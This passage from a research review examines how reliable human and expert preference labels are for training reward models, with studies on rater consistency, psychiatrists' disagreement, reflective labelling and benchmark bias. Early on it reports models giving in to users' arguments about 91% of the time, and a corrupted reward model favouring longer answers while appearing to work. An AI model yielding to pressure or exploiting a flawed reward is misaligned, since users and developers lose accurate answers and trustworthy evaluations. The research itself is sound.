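The participants' ordinary choices are also a concern, because they matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. If chance agreement is one half, that gives a kappa of about 0.12.

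Replacing people with language models doesn't solve the problem. Wu calmly told fifteen models that they had chosen the opposite answer. Nine almost always objected, but their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When Wu had the models record only their choice, without reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 went from accepting 1.5% of the false claims to 52%. When the user correctly stated a model's choice but argued for the other answer, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time.

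### Reward models trained on reversed labels

To test how unreliable labels affect training, Wu reversed the labels on a random share of 160,800 comparisons from the same dataset. He trained two reward models, one with 86 million weights and one with 2 billion, and tested both on 8,552 comparisons whose labels he had left unchanged.

| Labels reversed | Fall in the small model's accuracy | Small model's verdicts that changed |
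|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 20% | 2.5 points | — |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

As the share of wrong labels rose, accuracy barely changed at first, but the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank quickly. The gap had halved when 16% of the labels were wrong for the small model, and 33% for the larger one. Similarly, reversing 30% of the labels from the experts who choose answer B 85% of the time would cut B's lead from 1.73 to 0.58, but B would stay ahead until half of the labels were reversed. A developer who tracks only accuracy will therefore miss much of the damage from wrong labels.

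The shrinking gap matters when a developer uses the scores to choose between answers. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and selected the one each reward model scored highest. The answers selected using the model trained with half its labels reversed were no better than random, as scored by the model trained on the original labels. But the first model's own scores for the selected answers kept rising as the number of answers to choose from grew, so it appeared to be working. It had also come to give longer answers higher scores.

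When Wu reversed the 30% of labels on the clearest pairs, the reward model kept most of what it had learned, but reversing the 30% on the closest pairs wiped out nearly all of it. The three-day retest suggests that people are least reliable on close pairs, so their errors may do more harm than randomly scattered ones. However, real raters don't reverse every close call, and even the slight preferences in the retest came out the same way more often than not. Errors may also do less harm to the much larger reward models that companies use, since the larger of Wu's two models was more resistant to them.

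### Experts after three months

The case for expert raters would be stronger if training made people more consistent. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts, three from language-technology research and six from the IT industry, who had given patent-based business proposals separate scores for six qualities, including technical validity, innovativeness and market size.

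About three months later, the experts scored some of the proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point. Lin and colleagues don't give the number of scores, but it may be as small as eight, since a split of three, three and two would produce these percentages.

A preference label would be less sensitive to this drift than a score. If no score moves by more than a point, one proposal can overtake another only if they started level or one point apart. But expert judgement should be most useful on close pairs, since anyone can spot a large difference.

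Lin and colleagues also tested whether experts can explain their judgements well enough for a model to copy them. They altered a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to imitate each expert and counted how often it gave exactly the expert's score. Given only the expert's professional background, the model matched between 20% and 39% of the scores. Adding the expert's stated criteria raised the match rate for one of the nine experts and lowered it for seven, in one case by 13 percentage points. Adding the expert's reasoning about example proposals also had mixed but mostly negative effects.

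One explanation is that experts rely on knowledge they can't put into words, which would fit Spangher and colleagues' finding that written criteria miss part of what people prefer. Another is that the experts wrote down their criteria after scoring and partly rationalised their scores, much as Wu's raters did. The test used one small model and one method of altering it, and a stronger model might make better use of the same descriptions.

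### Three psychiatrists

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) examines how much psychiatrists agree when they score mental health advice, where bad answers can be fatal. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered the same 90 invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. Three certified psychiatrists practised with a detailed scoring guide for 90 minutes, then scored all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written each one.

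The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from who scored them. By convention, values under 0.40 are poor. The psychiatrists' agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight factors and was 0.269 overall.

The experts agreed least about boundaries, meaning whether an answer made an AI system's limits clear. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers because so few reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Of the 170 answers that A gave a 4, C gave 163 a 2.

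In interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Expert A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. Expert B wanted answers warm and practical enough that the person would go on to seek help. Expert C emphasised the person's culture and circumstances, which the AI couldn't know. They disagreed most on answers to people with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, where scores were on average 0.60 points from the mean, and least on ADHD, where the average was 0.46.

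Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging the scores produces a compromise that reflects no psychiatrist's actual judgement, and that a larger panel wouldn't solve this. The interviews support both conclusions. But the agreement figures probably make the problem look worse than it would be for a reward model trained on choices between answers. A strict marker and a lenient one can still prefer the same answer in every pair, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. An expert who gives nearly everything a 2 for boundaries mostly produces ties on that criterion, not opposite preferences. Agreement figures like these also come out low when the answers are similar in quality, as the four models' answers may be.

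All four models answered the same messages, so anyone with the published ratings could count how often two psychiatrists ranked a pair of answers in opposite orders. That figure would be more relevant to RLHF. Each psychiatrist scored each answer only once, so the study also can't separate a psychiatrist's philosophy from inconsistency in their scoring.

The harm scores are ambiguous too. Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on every factor, but elsewhere treat a high harm score as more harm. Expert C's harm scores averaged above 4.7, so C found either the most harm of the three experts or the least.

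### Disagreement that isn't noise

Developers commonly treat a split vote as error and keep the majority's choice. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption on two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had labelled each pair of answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, not counting pairs where everyone's preference was slight.

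The researchers read samples of these disagreements and identified ten causes, several of which could apply to the same pair. The most common was length, which was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer listed the considerations in 356 words, the other explained in 53 words that it depends on the person, and neither was wrong. Formatting, ambiguous requests and aesthetic taste were also common. Errors in the answers were a factor in 14% of one sample and 24% of the other, so some disagreement comes from raters missing or excusing a mistake.

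Reward models trained on the majority's choice lost the information about how much raters disagreed. On HelpSteer2's five-point scale, one of them predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between two answers when raters agreed, and a gap almost as large, 1.34, when they were strongly split.

A low agreement rate can also exaggerate how much raters disagree, because it counts cases where only one rater called a tie as disagreements. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), a test of AI systems that propose research ideas, two people gave the same verdict on 44% of comparisons and opposite verdicts on only 10%. In the other 46%, one called a tie and the other picked a winner.

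### Being consistent and being right

A rater can be consistent and still often be wrong, for example by always picking the longer answer. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two older open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, acted as automatic judges and each scored 300 short answers three times. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers and Qwen for 92.3%. But their scores correlated only weakly with the average score from nine human raters, at 0.275 and 0.340, and Llama's were 23 points too high on a 100-point scale.

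A group of raters can also be right when its members are inconsistent. Suppose nine physicians each pick the better of two answers 80% of the time, and their errors are random. Each will contradict themselves on about a third of repeated pairs, yet by Condorcet's jury theorem a majority of the nine will be right 98% of the time. Crowd workers who reliably prefer long, confident answers would contradict themselves less often, whether or not those answers are better.

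A changed answer may be an improvement. Lin's experts may have scored a proposal differently after three months because they had learned something about the market. A retest shows that a judgement changed, but not which judgement was better. Consistency tests help find raters who aren't reading and questions that nobody has a view on. Deciding who is right takes an outside check, such as a reference book, a patient's outcome or an error that one rater can point out to another.

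### What remains of the case for expert labels

Low agreement between experts only slightly weakens the argument for hiring them to judge questions whose answers can be checked. Psychiatrists who disagree about how warmly a chatbot should speak may still agree on what dose of lithium is dangerous.

The argument is weakened more on questions such as the pacing of a story, where most of the evidence is the experts' agreement. Trained readers of fiction provide some, since they usually preferred the same passages when they compared human writers with prompted chatbots. The three psychiatrists provide very little on boundaries, where one of them barely distinguished between the answers.

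Hiring more experts makes their average rating more reliable but costs more. If a single psychiatrist's overall reliability is 0.269, a standard formula predicts that it takes nine psychiatrists for the average to reach 0.75, which researchers conventionally call excellent. For judgements about boundaries, it takes 32. This would give a dependable estimate of the average psychiatrist's opinion, but that opinion might still describe a chatbot that no psychiatrist would recommend, such as one that gives half a reminder that it is an AI.

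In Coyne's terms, expert labels of this kind are evidence about what a profession thinks rather than about a fact. The developer should then sample the profession properly and keep the percentage of experts who gave each label. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their approach before they start and storing it with each label. They would also use strong disagreement as a signal that a chatbot should be more cautious or that a person should step in.

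A developer could hire either Expert A or Expert C and truthfully claim that a certified psychiatrist had approved its chatbot's answers, but the two chatbots would behave differently. Hiring only Expert C will produce one that keeps reminding people it isn't a professional, which may discourage someone with nobody else to talk to. With only Expert A, the chatbot will seldom give that reminder, and some users may rely on it too much.

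## What reflection changes in a rater's answers

People who want reward models to learn from reflective preferences expect raters to answer better when given more information, questions or time. Several research groups have tried to prompt this kind of reflection, but hardly any recorded the same person's choice between the same two answers before and after. Most of the evidence on how reflection changes preference labels is therefore indirect.

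### An interview, a written value and a vote

Klingefjord and colleagues tried out Moral Graph Elicitation on 500 Americans, chosen to match the country's mix of age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three messages that someone might send to a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and another from a parent whose ten-year-old wouldn't do his homework. The third asked what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used. The process took a median of 15 minutes:

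1. *Interview.* GPT-4 asks what ChatGPT should consider when it replies. Many people begin with a slogan or a rule, so the chatbot asks about a real choice they have made, or about someone they admire, and what mattered in that choice.
2. *Written value.* GPT-4 turns the answers into a "values card", with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to in such a case. The participant can ask for changes. GPT-4 then merges cards that express the same value.
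3. *Votes.* GPT-4 writes stories about an imaginary person who moves from one value to another. Each participant reads three and says whether the person became wiser, meaning that the new value clarifies what was important about the old one or balances it with something else that matters.
4. *Graph.* If a majority says yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one for that kind of situation. They rank the values with PageRank, an algorithm devised for ranking web pages, which gives an arrow more weight if it comes from a value that itself ranks highly.

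The final graph has 85 values and 100 arrows. In the homework case, participants agreed that someone who moved from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity had become wiser, because both are meant to give a sense of achievement and igniting curiosity does so more effectively. They saw no such gain in moving between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment, so the graph has no arrow between those two.

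Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process. The researchers also showed people their own value beside two neighbouring values, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% thought their value's position was fair. Two comparison groups of 300 people, who voted on each other's statements on the website Polis, rated their process lower. All these figures measure satisfaction with a procedure. In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues treat the 89% as evidence that people endorse the wiser value over their own, but someone can think a vote was fair and still disagree with the result.

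A published transcript shows how much the interviewer can matter. The participant began by calling abortion murder. Asked about their own life, they remembered a pregnancy scare at college, when they would have had an abortion, and said they hadn't fully considered the outcome. GPT-4 then wrote a card telling ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs. The participant said three times that this should apply only to Christians. The chatbot replied that the card would guide only ChatGPT's conversations with this participant, although the graph is meant to guide a model that many people use. The card has no such restriction, so it is more tolerant than the participant was.

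Klingefjord and colleagues also claim that people with relevant experience become prominent without anyone naming experts in advance. To test this, they searched the abortion interviews for participants who mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The 60 they found expressed 20 different values. The most common, "Informed Autonomy", came up in about 13 of the 60 interviews (22%). As the votes came in, it rose towards the top of the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a simple vote count.

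This result concerns one value in one scenario, and more than three quarters of the experienced participants expressed a different value. The participant in the transcript would probably count as experienced too, but others voted a different value wiser than theirs. The experience involved is also closer to what Mill required of a judge than to professional training, so the result is weak evidence about physicians or novelists.

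The researchers hadn't yet trained a model on the graph, and all their participants were American. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and the researchers don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could find out by giving half the participants the opposite story, in which someone moves from curiosity to discipline. If most of them also called that person wiser, the votes would be measuring how persuasive GPT-4's stories are.

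### Seeing the assumptions behind an answer

Ye and colleagues used a task closer to ordinary labelling. They recruited five computer science graduate students who were likely to have views on how AI should behave. Each chose a difficult request, ranked four possible answers to it, and wrote a specification describing the ideal answer and the factors an assistant must get right. This ranking stage took about ten minutes.

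The students then spent about 35 minutes with a "conceptual multiverse", a branching set of decisions that lead to different answers. The first decision was what the user is trying to accomplish, the next was what problems might follow from helping, and later ones covered what to say and how. The multiverses averaged 394 answers. The students marked paths through the multiverse as ideal, acceptable or unacceptable, and then said whether they wanted to revise their specification.

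| Request | First ideal answer | After exploring the alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Why are skin-whitening products popular in some Asian countries? | Say that they promote a harmful beauty standard, without lecturing | Changed: give the history and the business context, then ask what the user wants to explore |
| Polish an essay that calls colonisation a blessing for indigenous people | Refuse, and offer a balanced account | Same refusal, with a new factor: how people could use the information to do harm |
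| Write about curing cancer with cow urine | Warn that the evidence is inconclusive, while acknowledging the user's religion | Same answer, with three new factors, such as deferring to a medical professional |
| Is homosexuality a sin? | Ask which religious tradition the user means | Added a second ideal answer: a neutral overview |
| How can I cheat in an exam? | Refuse, and explain the consequences | Same refusal, plus an offer to help the user do well honestly |

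Only the first student replaced the ideal answer, and one other added an alternative to it. The rest kept their position and gave better reasons for it. The student with the colonisation essay considered making an exception for a class exercise, but returned to refusing after realising that other people could exploit the exception. The student's preference label would be the same before and after reflection, although the student now had a reason for refusing that held up against an objection.

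Some of the change may have come from raters answering a different question. The student with the cow urine request said they had ranked by their own preferences, while the multiverse made them imagine many different users. The doctors in the warfarin example faced the same ambiguity about whose preferences to use, and a clearer instruction might have the same effect as reflection in less time. Reflection didn't reliably increase confidence, which rose for three students and fell for two.

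Everyone used the multiverse second and spent longer on it, so the extra time alone could explain some of the revisions. Nobody ranked the original four answers again, and no independent judge compared the two versions of each specification.

Ye and colleagues also ran a version in which five students wrote philosophical essays. One student reversed their answer to whether being identical differs from being indistinguishable. They worried about "abdicating my inquiry to the structure", but found the experience very helpful in the end. Someone who explores a ready-made set of options may discover what they think or just adopt the way the options are organised.

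### Reasons before the label

Wu found that people defend choices they never made, and so recommended that raters state their criteria before they choose. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tested a related procedure in which people reflect on their reasons before labelling. Their 21 participants judged whether an agent in a simple computer game behaved respectfully as it picked apples near other agents' orchards.

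Each participant first commented on a few varied examples. GPT-3.5 guessed which features of the behaviour the participant had relied on and suggested others to consider, and the participant responded. The participant then commented on the examples that were hardest for the model to classify and labelled 50 new scenarios. A language model used the conversation to predict those labels. In a second study, nine people went through the same process with moral dilemmas about a self-driving car.

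Across the two studies, the predictions were 9% to 12% more accurate than those of a version that used people's explanations of examples but no reflective dialogue. Accuracy here means agreement with the labels each participant gave after the dialogue. The model may have captured participants' existing views better, or participants may have adopted its suggestions. For example, GPT-3.5 might suggest that taking apples from an absent owner's orchard is disrespectful, and a participant who had never thought about this might then apply the rule. The predictions would improve because the dialogue had given the participant a new standard.

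A developer could separate these explanations by also having people label some scenarios before the dialogue. If the dialogue reveals a standard they already had, it should also help predict those earlier labels. But Blair and colleagues think people often form their preferences through reflection, in which case there may be no earlier standard to find. They would expect the later labels to be better, but accuracy at predicting those labels can't show whether they are.

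### Changing the choices while the goal stays fixed

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, avoided this uncertainty by telling participants which outcomes to prefer. Participants learned a game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for every coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short paths through it.

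Even with these fixed rewards, there is more than one sensible way to choose between paths. Suppose two paths start eight moves from the destination and last five moves each. One collects four coins while driving away from the destination, so it scores −1 and ends 13 moves away. The other collects nothing and scores −5, but ends three moves away.

A rater who counts only the points within each path will prefer the first, which collects the coins, by 4 points. A rater who asks which path shows better decisions will prefer the second, because a driver who plays perfectly afterward, with no more coins to collect, finishes with 42 points after the second path and 36 after the first. Under the logistic formula that reward models use, raters who count points would choose the first path 98% of the time, and raters who judge decisions would choose it less than 1% of the time.

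The researchers tried to move people towards each rule and compared them with a group that they hadn't influenced.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Moved towards counting points? | Moved towards judging decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each path's score under the rule, without telling people to use it | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate the score | 10 | Yes | Yes |
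| Taught people in one game and tested them in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No clear change |

In the last experiment, the usual question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking instead which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people towards counting points. In a version of the game with random jumps, the researchers meant one question to make people consider where a path would leave the vehicle as well as the points it earned. It moved their choices significantly towards judging decisions instead. So rewording a question can change the labels in a direction the developer didn't intend.

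People can also follow their training correctly and produce worse data. The researchers taught some people to count points, and they did so, but the rewards an algorithm learned from their choices led to good play less often than those it learned from untrained people. The researchers thought this was because such choices give limited information about the underlying rewards.

### Calibration or steering

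At least in the game, Hatgis-Kessell's training changed how people expressed a goal without changing the goal itself. Everybody there knew the goal, and the researchers could check the results against it. Researchers have no such check for most questions people ask chat models. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also point out that most chat training concerns single answers, for which the two rules mostly agree. Their experiments are therefore more useful as evidence that wording and training can change people's choices than as a guide to how a company should train its raters.

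Training can reasonably be called calibration if evidence other than the trainer's opinion shows that raters now judge better by a standard they already accept. Teaching raters to look up doses in a reference book is calibration, because a rater who wanted the correct answer would welcome the correction. If the only sign of success is that raters agree with the trainer, the training is steering. The strictest of the three psychiatrists who disagreed about boundaries could teach the other two to mark the same way. They would then agree more, but that wouldn't show whether strict reminders help patients.

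Steering can be legitimate. Under Coyne's extension role, designers may train raters to judge as the designers would, but they can't then present the labels as independent evidence of what people want. Outsiders often can't tell whether a company's labels reflect its designers' judgment or the raters' own, because, as Coyne notes, developers' technical reports often explain their instructions and checks only in part, or not at all.

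Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters construct some preferences on the spot, and the distinction is harder to apply to these. Training can't bring such choices closer to an existing preference, but a developer can still check how arbitrary they are. Half the raters could practise on examples that favour blunt answers, and the other half on examples that favour comforting ones. If the two groups then choose differently on new pairs, their choices reflect the examples more than the raters themselves.

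### Learning that a machine wrote it

A few weeks after the blind literary contest, Chakrabarty and Dhillon invited all 28 trained writers to a debriefing that revealed which passages an AI had written, and 21 took part. Beforehand, each received 15 pairs of passages with the judges' choices and explanations. In ten pairs, a judge had preferred an AI's passage to the writer's own, and in the other five, the writer had preferred an AI's passage to another writer's. During the hour-long interviews, the researchers planned to read the writers' own reasons back to them and ask how they felt about them now.

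Some writers questioned their criteria. One said they had mainly looked for readability and might have chosen the easier passage over the more original one. Others explained how the AI could have done so well, such as by pointing out that it can produce polished prose at the first attempt while people need many revisions. One writer said the model had found patterns in a huge amount of text, as a way to "rationalize" the result. Several were mainly shocked, or concluded that AI was more capable than they had thought.

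The writer who worried about readability comes closest to reflection, because they named a standard they hold and a way the choice might have fallen short of it. The same criticism would apply to a readable passage by a person. The explanations about revision and patterns account for how the passage came to be good but give no reason to think it was worse.

The writers also had a motive to back away from their choices. One said, "you want to always be picking the person." Wu's raters defended answers they had rejected, and some of these writers may have been explaining away answers they had really preferred. The interviews can't show whether they were, because a new criterion can be sincere even if someone adopts it only after learning a fact that makes them want it.

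A second blind contest, with new pairs of passages, could help show whether the writer who regretted choosing readable prose was reflecting or rationalising. If the regret came from reflection, the writer should choose the more distinctive passage more often than before, whoever wrote it, but if it was rationalisation, the choices should look like the old ones. A comparison group of writers who hadn't been interviewed would show how much choices change anyway.

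Some writers came to place the value of writing outside the text. One described writing as a way of seeing or thinking, which AI removes, and another said that readers buy a book expecting a mind behind it. These may be values that the blind contest could not record. But a developer can't use them to label a chat model's answers, because a machine usually wrote both of the answers being compared, so a preference for a human author favours neither.

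### Asking again after the consequences

Another way to test a change of mind is to ask about it later. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines "reflective endorsement" as how far a person supports the course that events took, judging by the preferences they end up with. A company that trains raters could ask them months later whether they stand by what the training did to their choices. This would reveal steering that people come to resent, but not steering that worked so well that they no longer mind it, as with the reader who gradually got used to clichés. Raters' answers would also depend on when the company asks.

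Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, collected such later judgements from eight people over two weeks. A browser extension asked them to rate conversations with chatbots for qualities such as accuracy, relevance and trustworthiness. If it later detected a related event, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel, it asked whether they would change their ratings. The extension recorded 182 conversations, and participants later reflected on 71 of them.

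Ratings of trust and relevance changed most, and most changes in trust were downward. Participants attributed these changes to checking other sources and going back over their options, not just to the passage of time. Harsanyi had this kind of correction in mind.

The evidence is thin, however. The change in trust was barely significant (p = 0.045), and the extension asked about six qualities. If the researchers tested all six, the chance of at least one such result would be roughly one in four even with no real change. The related event also doesn't prove that anyone acted on the chatbot's advice.

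Later ratings are also limited for training a reward model because they cover only the answer that someone acted on. Someone who books a hotel on a chatbot's advice finds out what that hotel is like, but not what the hotel in the rejected answer is like. After a bad night they may trust the advice less, even if the other hotel was worse.

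## Whether expert or reflective labels make better reward models

Training a chat model on expert or revised labels may not improve its answers, even though experts catch errors that lay raters miss and people sometimes change a choice once they know more. A reward model can average out some careless labels and can learn unintended patterns even from careful ones. Training otherwise identical models on each kind of label and comparing their answers would test this directly.

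### A matched test

Such a test would have four steps:

1. The developer collects one set of prompts, with two answers to each.
2. Lay raters and experts label the same pairs under the same instructions. The lay raters then see a case against their choice and may revise it, which gives a third set of labels.
3. The developer trains one reward model on each set, and uses each reward model to train a copy of the same chat model.
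4. New users and new experts, who supplied none of the labels, compare the chat models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. Someone also checks the facts.

In the last step, both users and experts need to compare the chat models. If both groups prefer the model trained on expert labels, the developer has a good reason to pay for experts. If each group prefers the model trained on its own labels, the test has measured a difference in taste, and the developer still has to decide whom to serve.

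The developer should also run the test with equal budgets, because giving each group the same number of labels hides the trade-off between price and accuracy. Suppose an expert label costs as much as five lay labels, and experts pick the better answer 80% of the time. If each lay rater is right 70% of the time and they err independently, a majority of five is right 84% of the time, so lay labels are the better buy. If each is right only 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time and the expert is worth the money. If most lay raters prefer the worse answer because it is longer, and each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

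A brief search turned up no published study that tests whether expert or reflective labels make better reward models, although one may exist. Some of the data for such a test is already public. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the MultiPref dataset has 10,461 pairs of answers, each labeled by two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowd workers. Anyone could train one reward model on the experts' labels and another on the crowd workers' without collecting new data.

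The *ResponseRank* experiments mix expert and crowd labels. For each pair of answers, they train on one of four labels, drawn at random, and test against the majority of all four, leaving out ties. When both experts choose one answer and both crowd workers choose the other, the vote is tied, so the test leaves out the pairs that would reveal most about how the two groups differ.

### The home advantage in testing

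Developers usually test a reward model by holding back some of the labels and counting how often the model picks the answer the rater chose, so a model can look good whoever the raters were. In the earlier example, lay raters chose answer A over answer B 60% of the time and experts chose A 15% of the time. A reward model trained on lay labels therefore scores A higher and one trained on expert labels scores B higher, and each matches most of its own raters' choices.

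| Reward model | Accuracy on lay labels | Accuracy on expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on lay labels | 60% | 15% |
| Trained on expert labels | 40% | 85% |

Each model predicts its own raters' labels better than the other model does. The expert-trained model also scores higher on its own raters' labels than the other model does on its own, but only because the experts agreed with one another more. A high score of this kind doesn't show that the labels are good, since raters who always chose the longer answer could produce a model that scores 100% on their labels.

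The closest thing to a matched test shows this effect in real data. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that proposes research ideas to suit a particular researcher. Two PhD researchers and three language models each rated the same 2,000 ideas, five for each of 400 research requests. The team then trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores from 320 of the requests and tested every reward model against every rater on the other 80. The table shows how often three of these reward models put two ideas in the same order as the rater. Guessing would give about 50%.

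| Whose ratings the model had to predict | Trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings | Trained on PhD 1's ratings | Trained on PhD 2's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| PhD 1 | 54.4% | 76.6% | 74.7% |
| PhD 2 | 45.8% | 74.6% | 80.0% |

If a developer tested each of these three reward models only on its own rater, the one trained on Haiku's ratings would look best, even though it is nearly useless for predicting what either person likes. A model's accuracy on its own rater depends partly on how predictable that rater is, and a language model that scores ideas against a fixed list of qualities is probably easier to predict than a person who gives one overall rating.

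The model trained on each researcher's ratings predicted the other researcher's ratings about 75% of the time, so the two seem to share some of their taste. The comparison between people and AI raters isn't quite even, because the reward models trained on AI ratings also received a review of the literature. The study also doesn't compare lay and expert raters. The requests ranged from life sciences to law, so the PhD researchers were probably outside their own fields for many of them.

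Gu and colleagues also used each reward model to train a small model to write ideas. PhD 1 preferred its ideas to those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model, in 19 of 30 pairs, and PhD 2 did so in 17 of 30. Chance alone would produce 19 or more about one time in ten. The three AI raters also compared ideas from one another's models, and each preferred the model trained on its own ratings. The two human raters did not make that comparison, so the study can't show whether they would have noticed if their model had been trained on someone else's labels.

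Public benchmarks draw their test pairs from many sources, which reduces but does not remove the advantage of models trained on similar data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that 16 of the top 20 reward models on RewardBench, long the standard benchmark, shared a base model or had very similar training data. As models' scores on RewardBench rose from about 80 to over 90, their scores on newer benchmarks did not consistently improve.

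Benchmark scores are also poor predictors of the quality of the chat model that comes out of training. One reason, Gehrmann suggests, is that benchmarks mostly count whether the better answer gets the higher score, whereas some training methods also use the size of the gap between the two scores. In Wu's experiment with reversed labels, for example, the gaps shrank long before accuracy fell much. Gehrmann also cites a finding that pessimistic evaluations of a reward model predict the resulting chat model's quality better than the average score does.

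### Learning from writers' edits

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) used experts' edits instead of their choices between answers. It started with 1,282 paragraphs that language models had written and trained writers had improved, with quality scores from 1 to 10 before and after editing. Each edit implies a preference label, since the writer presumably thinks the new version is better. Editing also avoids making a rater choose between two bad answers, as ordinary labeling can.

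The researchers trained their Writing Quality Reward Models on 1,000 of these paragraphs. They tested the models on a benchmark of 4,729 pairs of texts drawn from five existing datasets. The best model picked the preferred text 74.3% of the time on average, but its accuracy varied widely across the five datasets.

| Part of the benchmark | Who judged | What they compared | Pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
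| Synthetic Mirror | Experts | Human and AI writing | 1,120 | 99.8% |
| Art or Artifice | Experts | Long texts by people and AI | 144 | 80.6% |
| LAMP | Experts | AI paragraphs and writers' edits of them | 1,206 | 72.6% |
| Style Mimic | Experts | Two human passages | 300 | 67.3% |
| LM Arena | Crowd | Two AI answers | 1,959 | 51.0% |

Accuracy averages 80% on the four expert-labelled parts and is no better than guessing on the crowd-labelled part. Crowd votes make up 41% of the benchmark, so overall accuracy would be 70% if every pair counted equally.

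The expert results are less impressive than the 80% average suggests. The AI-text detector Pangram scored 100% on Synthetic Mirror, so a model can pass that part by recognising machine prose without judging its quality. The LAMP test pairs come from the same collection of edits as the training data. On the other three parts, OpenAI's o3, which had no training on the edits, equalled or beat the specialised model, scoring 85.4% on Art or Artifice, 67.5% on Style Mimic and 59.6% on LM Arena. Training on 1,000 edited paragraphs taught a small model to prefer human writing to AI writing, and edited AI writing to unedited, but there is little sign that it taught the model to judge two good human passages better than a general-purpose model.

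The failure on LM Arena is hard to interpret. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that crowd votes may be noisy and cover broader tastes, and no model they tested got above 60%. Nobody trained a reward model on 1,000 crowd-labelled pairs for comparison, so we can't tell whether it would have done better. If it had predicted the crowd well and the experts badly, that would suggest the two groups have stable but different tastes. If it had also failed on the crowd's votes, the votes would look more like noise.

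Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested whether the reward model could improve new writing. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. A version of each model that had learned from the writers' edits then produced 20 revisions of every draft, and the reward model scored them. Without seeing the scores, nine experienced writers ranked three texts for each prompt: the draft, a random revision, and the highest-scoring revision. Three writers ranked each set. The highest-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58, against 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the draft.

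Scores predicted a writer's preference more reliably when they were further apart. A writer preferred the higher-scoring of two texts 66% of the time overall, but only 55% when the scores were within half a point of each other and 80% when they were more than three points apart. Low accuracy matters less on pairs that the model scores similarly, since a small difference in reward has little effect on training.

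This is a better test than counting matches with old labels, because it uses new text and new judgements. But the nine writers came from the mailing lists of leading American writing programmes, and writers with similar training had made the edits, so the reward model was again judged by people like those it had learned from. No general readers ranked the same texts. We also don't know whether labels were the best way to please these writers. In the literary contest, fine-tuning on authors' books was enough to please trained readers, without any preference labels.

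A later experiment in the same paper is more circular. Chakrabarty and colleagues retrained the model after adding 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, all scored 10, and 80 paragraphs that writing students had published in respected magazines, all scored 7.5. The new model gave passages by award-winning authors a median score of 8.9, while passages that language models wrote from a short prompt got medians of 4.8 to 6.6. The researchers conclude that language models write far less well than trained writers. That may have been true of the models they tested, but the reward model had just been trained to give award-winning authors full marks.

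### Raters with degrees and jobs in the field

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) hired specialists on a much larger scale for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of 40,476 pairs of answers in four groups. Raters of science and mathematics answers needed a degree in a relevant subject, raters of code needed work experience in software engineering, and raters of answers in other languages needed to be fluent in them. Raters in the general group had no such requirement. Three to five people judged each pair and wrote a short justification. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part.

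The specialists agreed with each other no more than the general raters did. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was about 0.90 for general, science and code answers. These figures are high mainly because the researchers kept only the three labels that agreed most closely for each pair and discarded pairs on which raters still differed widely. That filter would also remove disagreements like the psychiatrists' about boundaries.

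Wang and colleagues trained reward models of the same size on different groups of labels and tested them on two benchmarks. RM-Bench covers chat, safety, mathematics and code, and JudgeBench tests whether a model can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

| Labels used for training | Pairs collected | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
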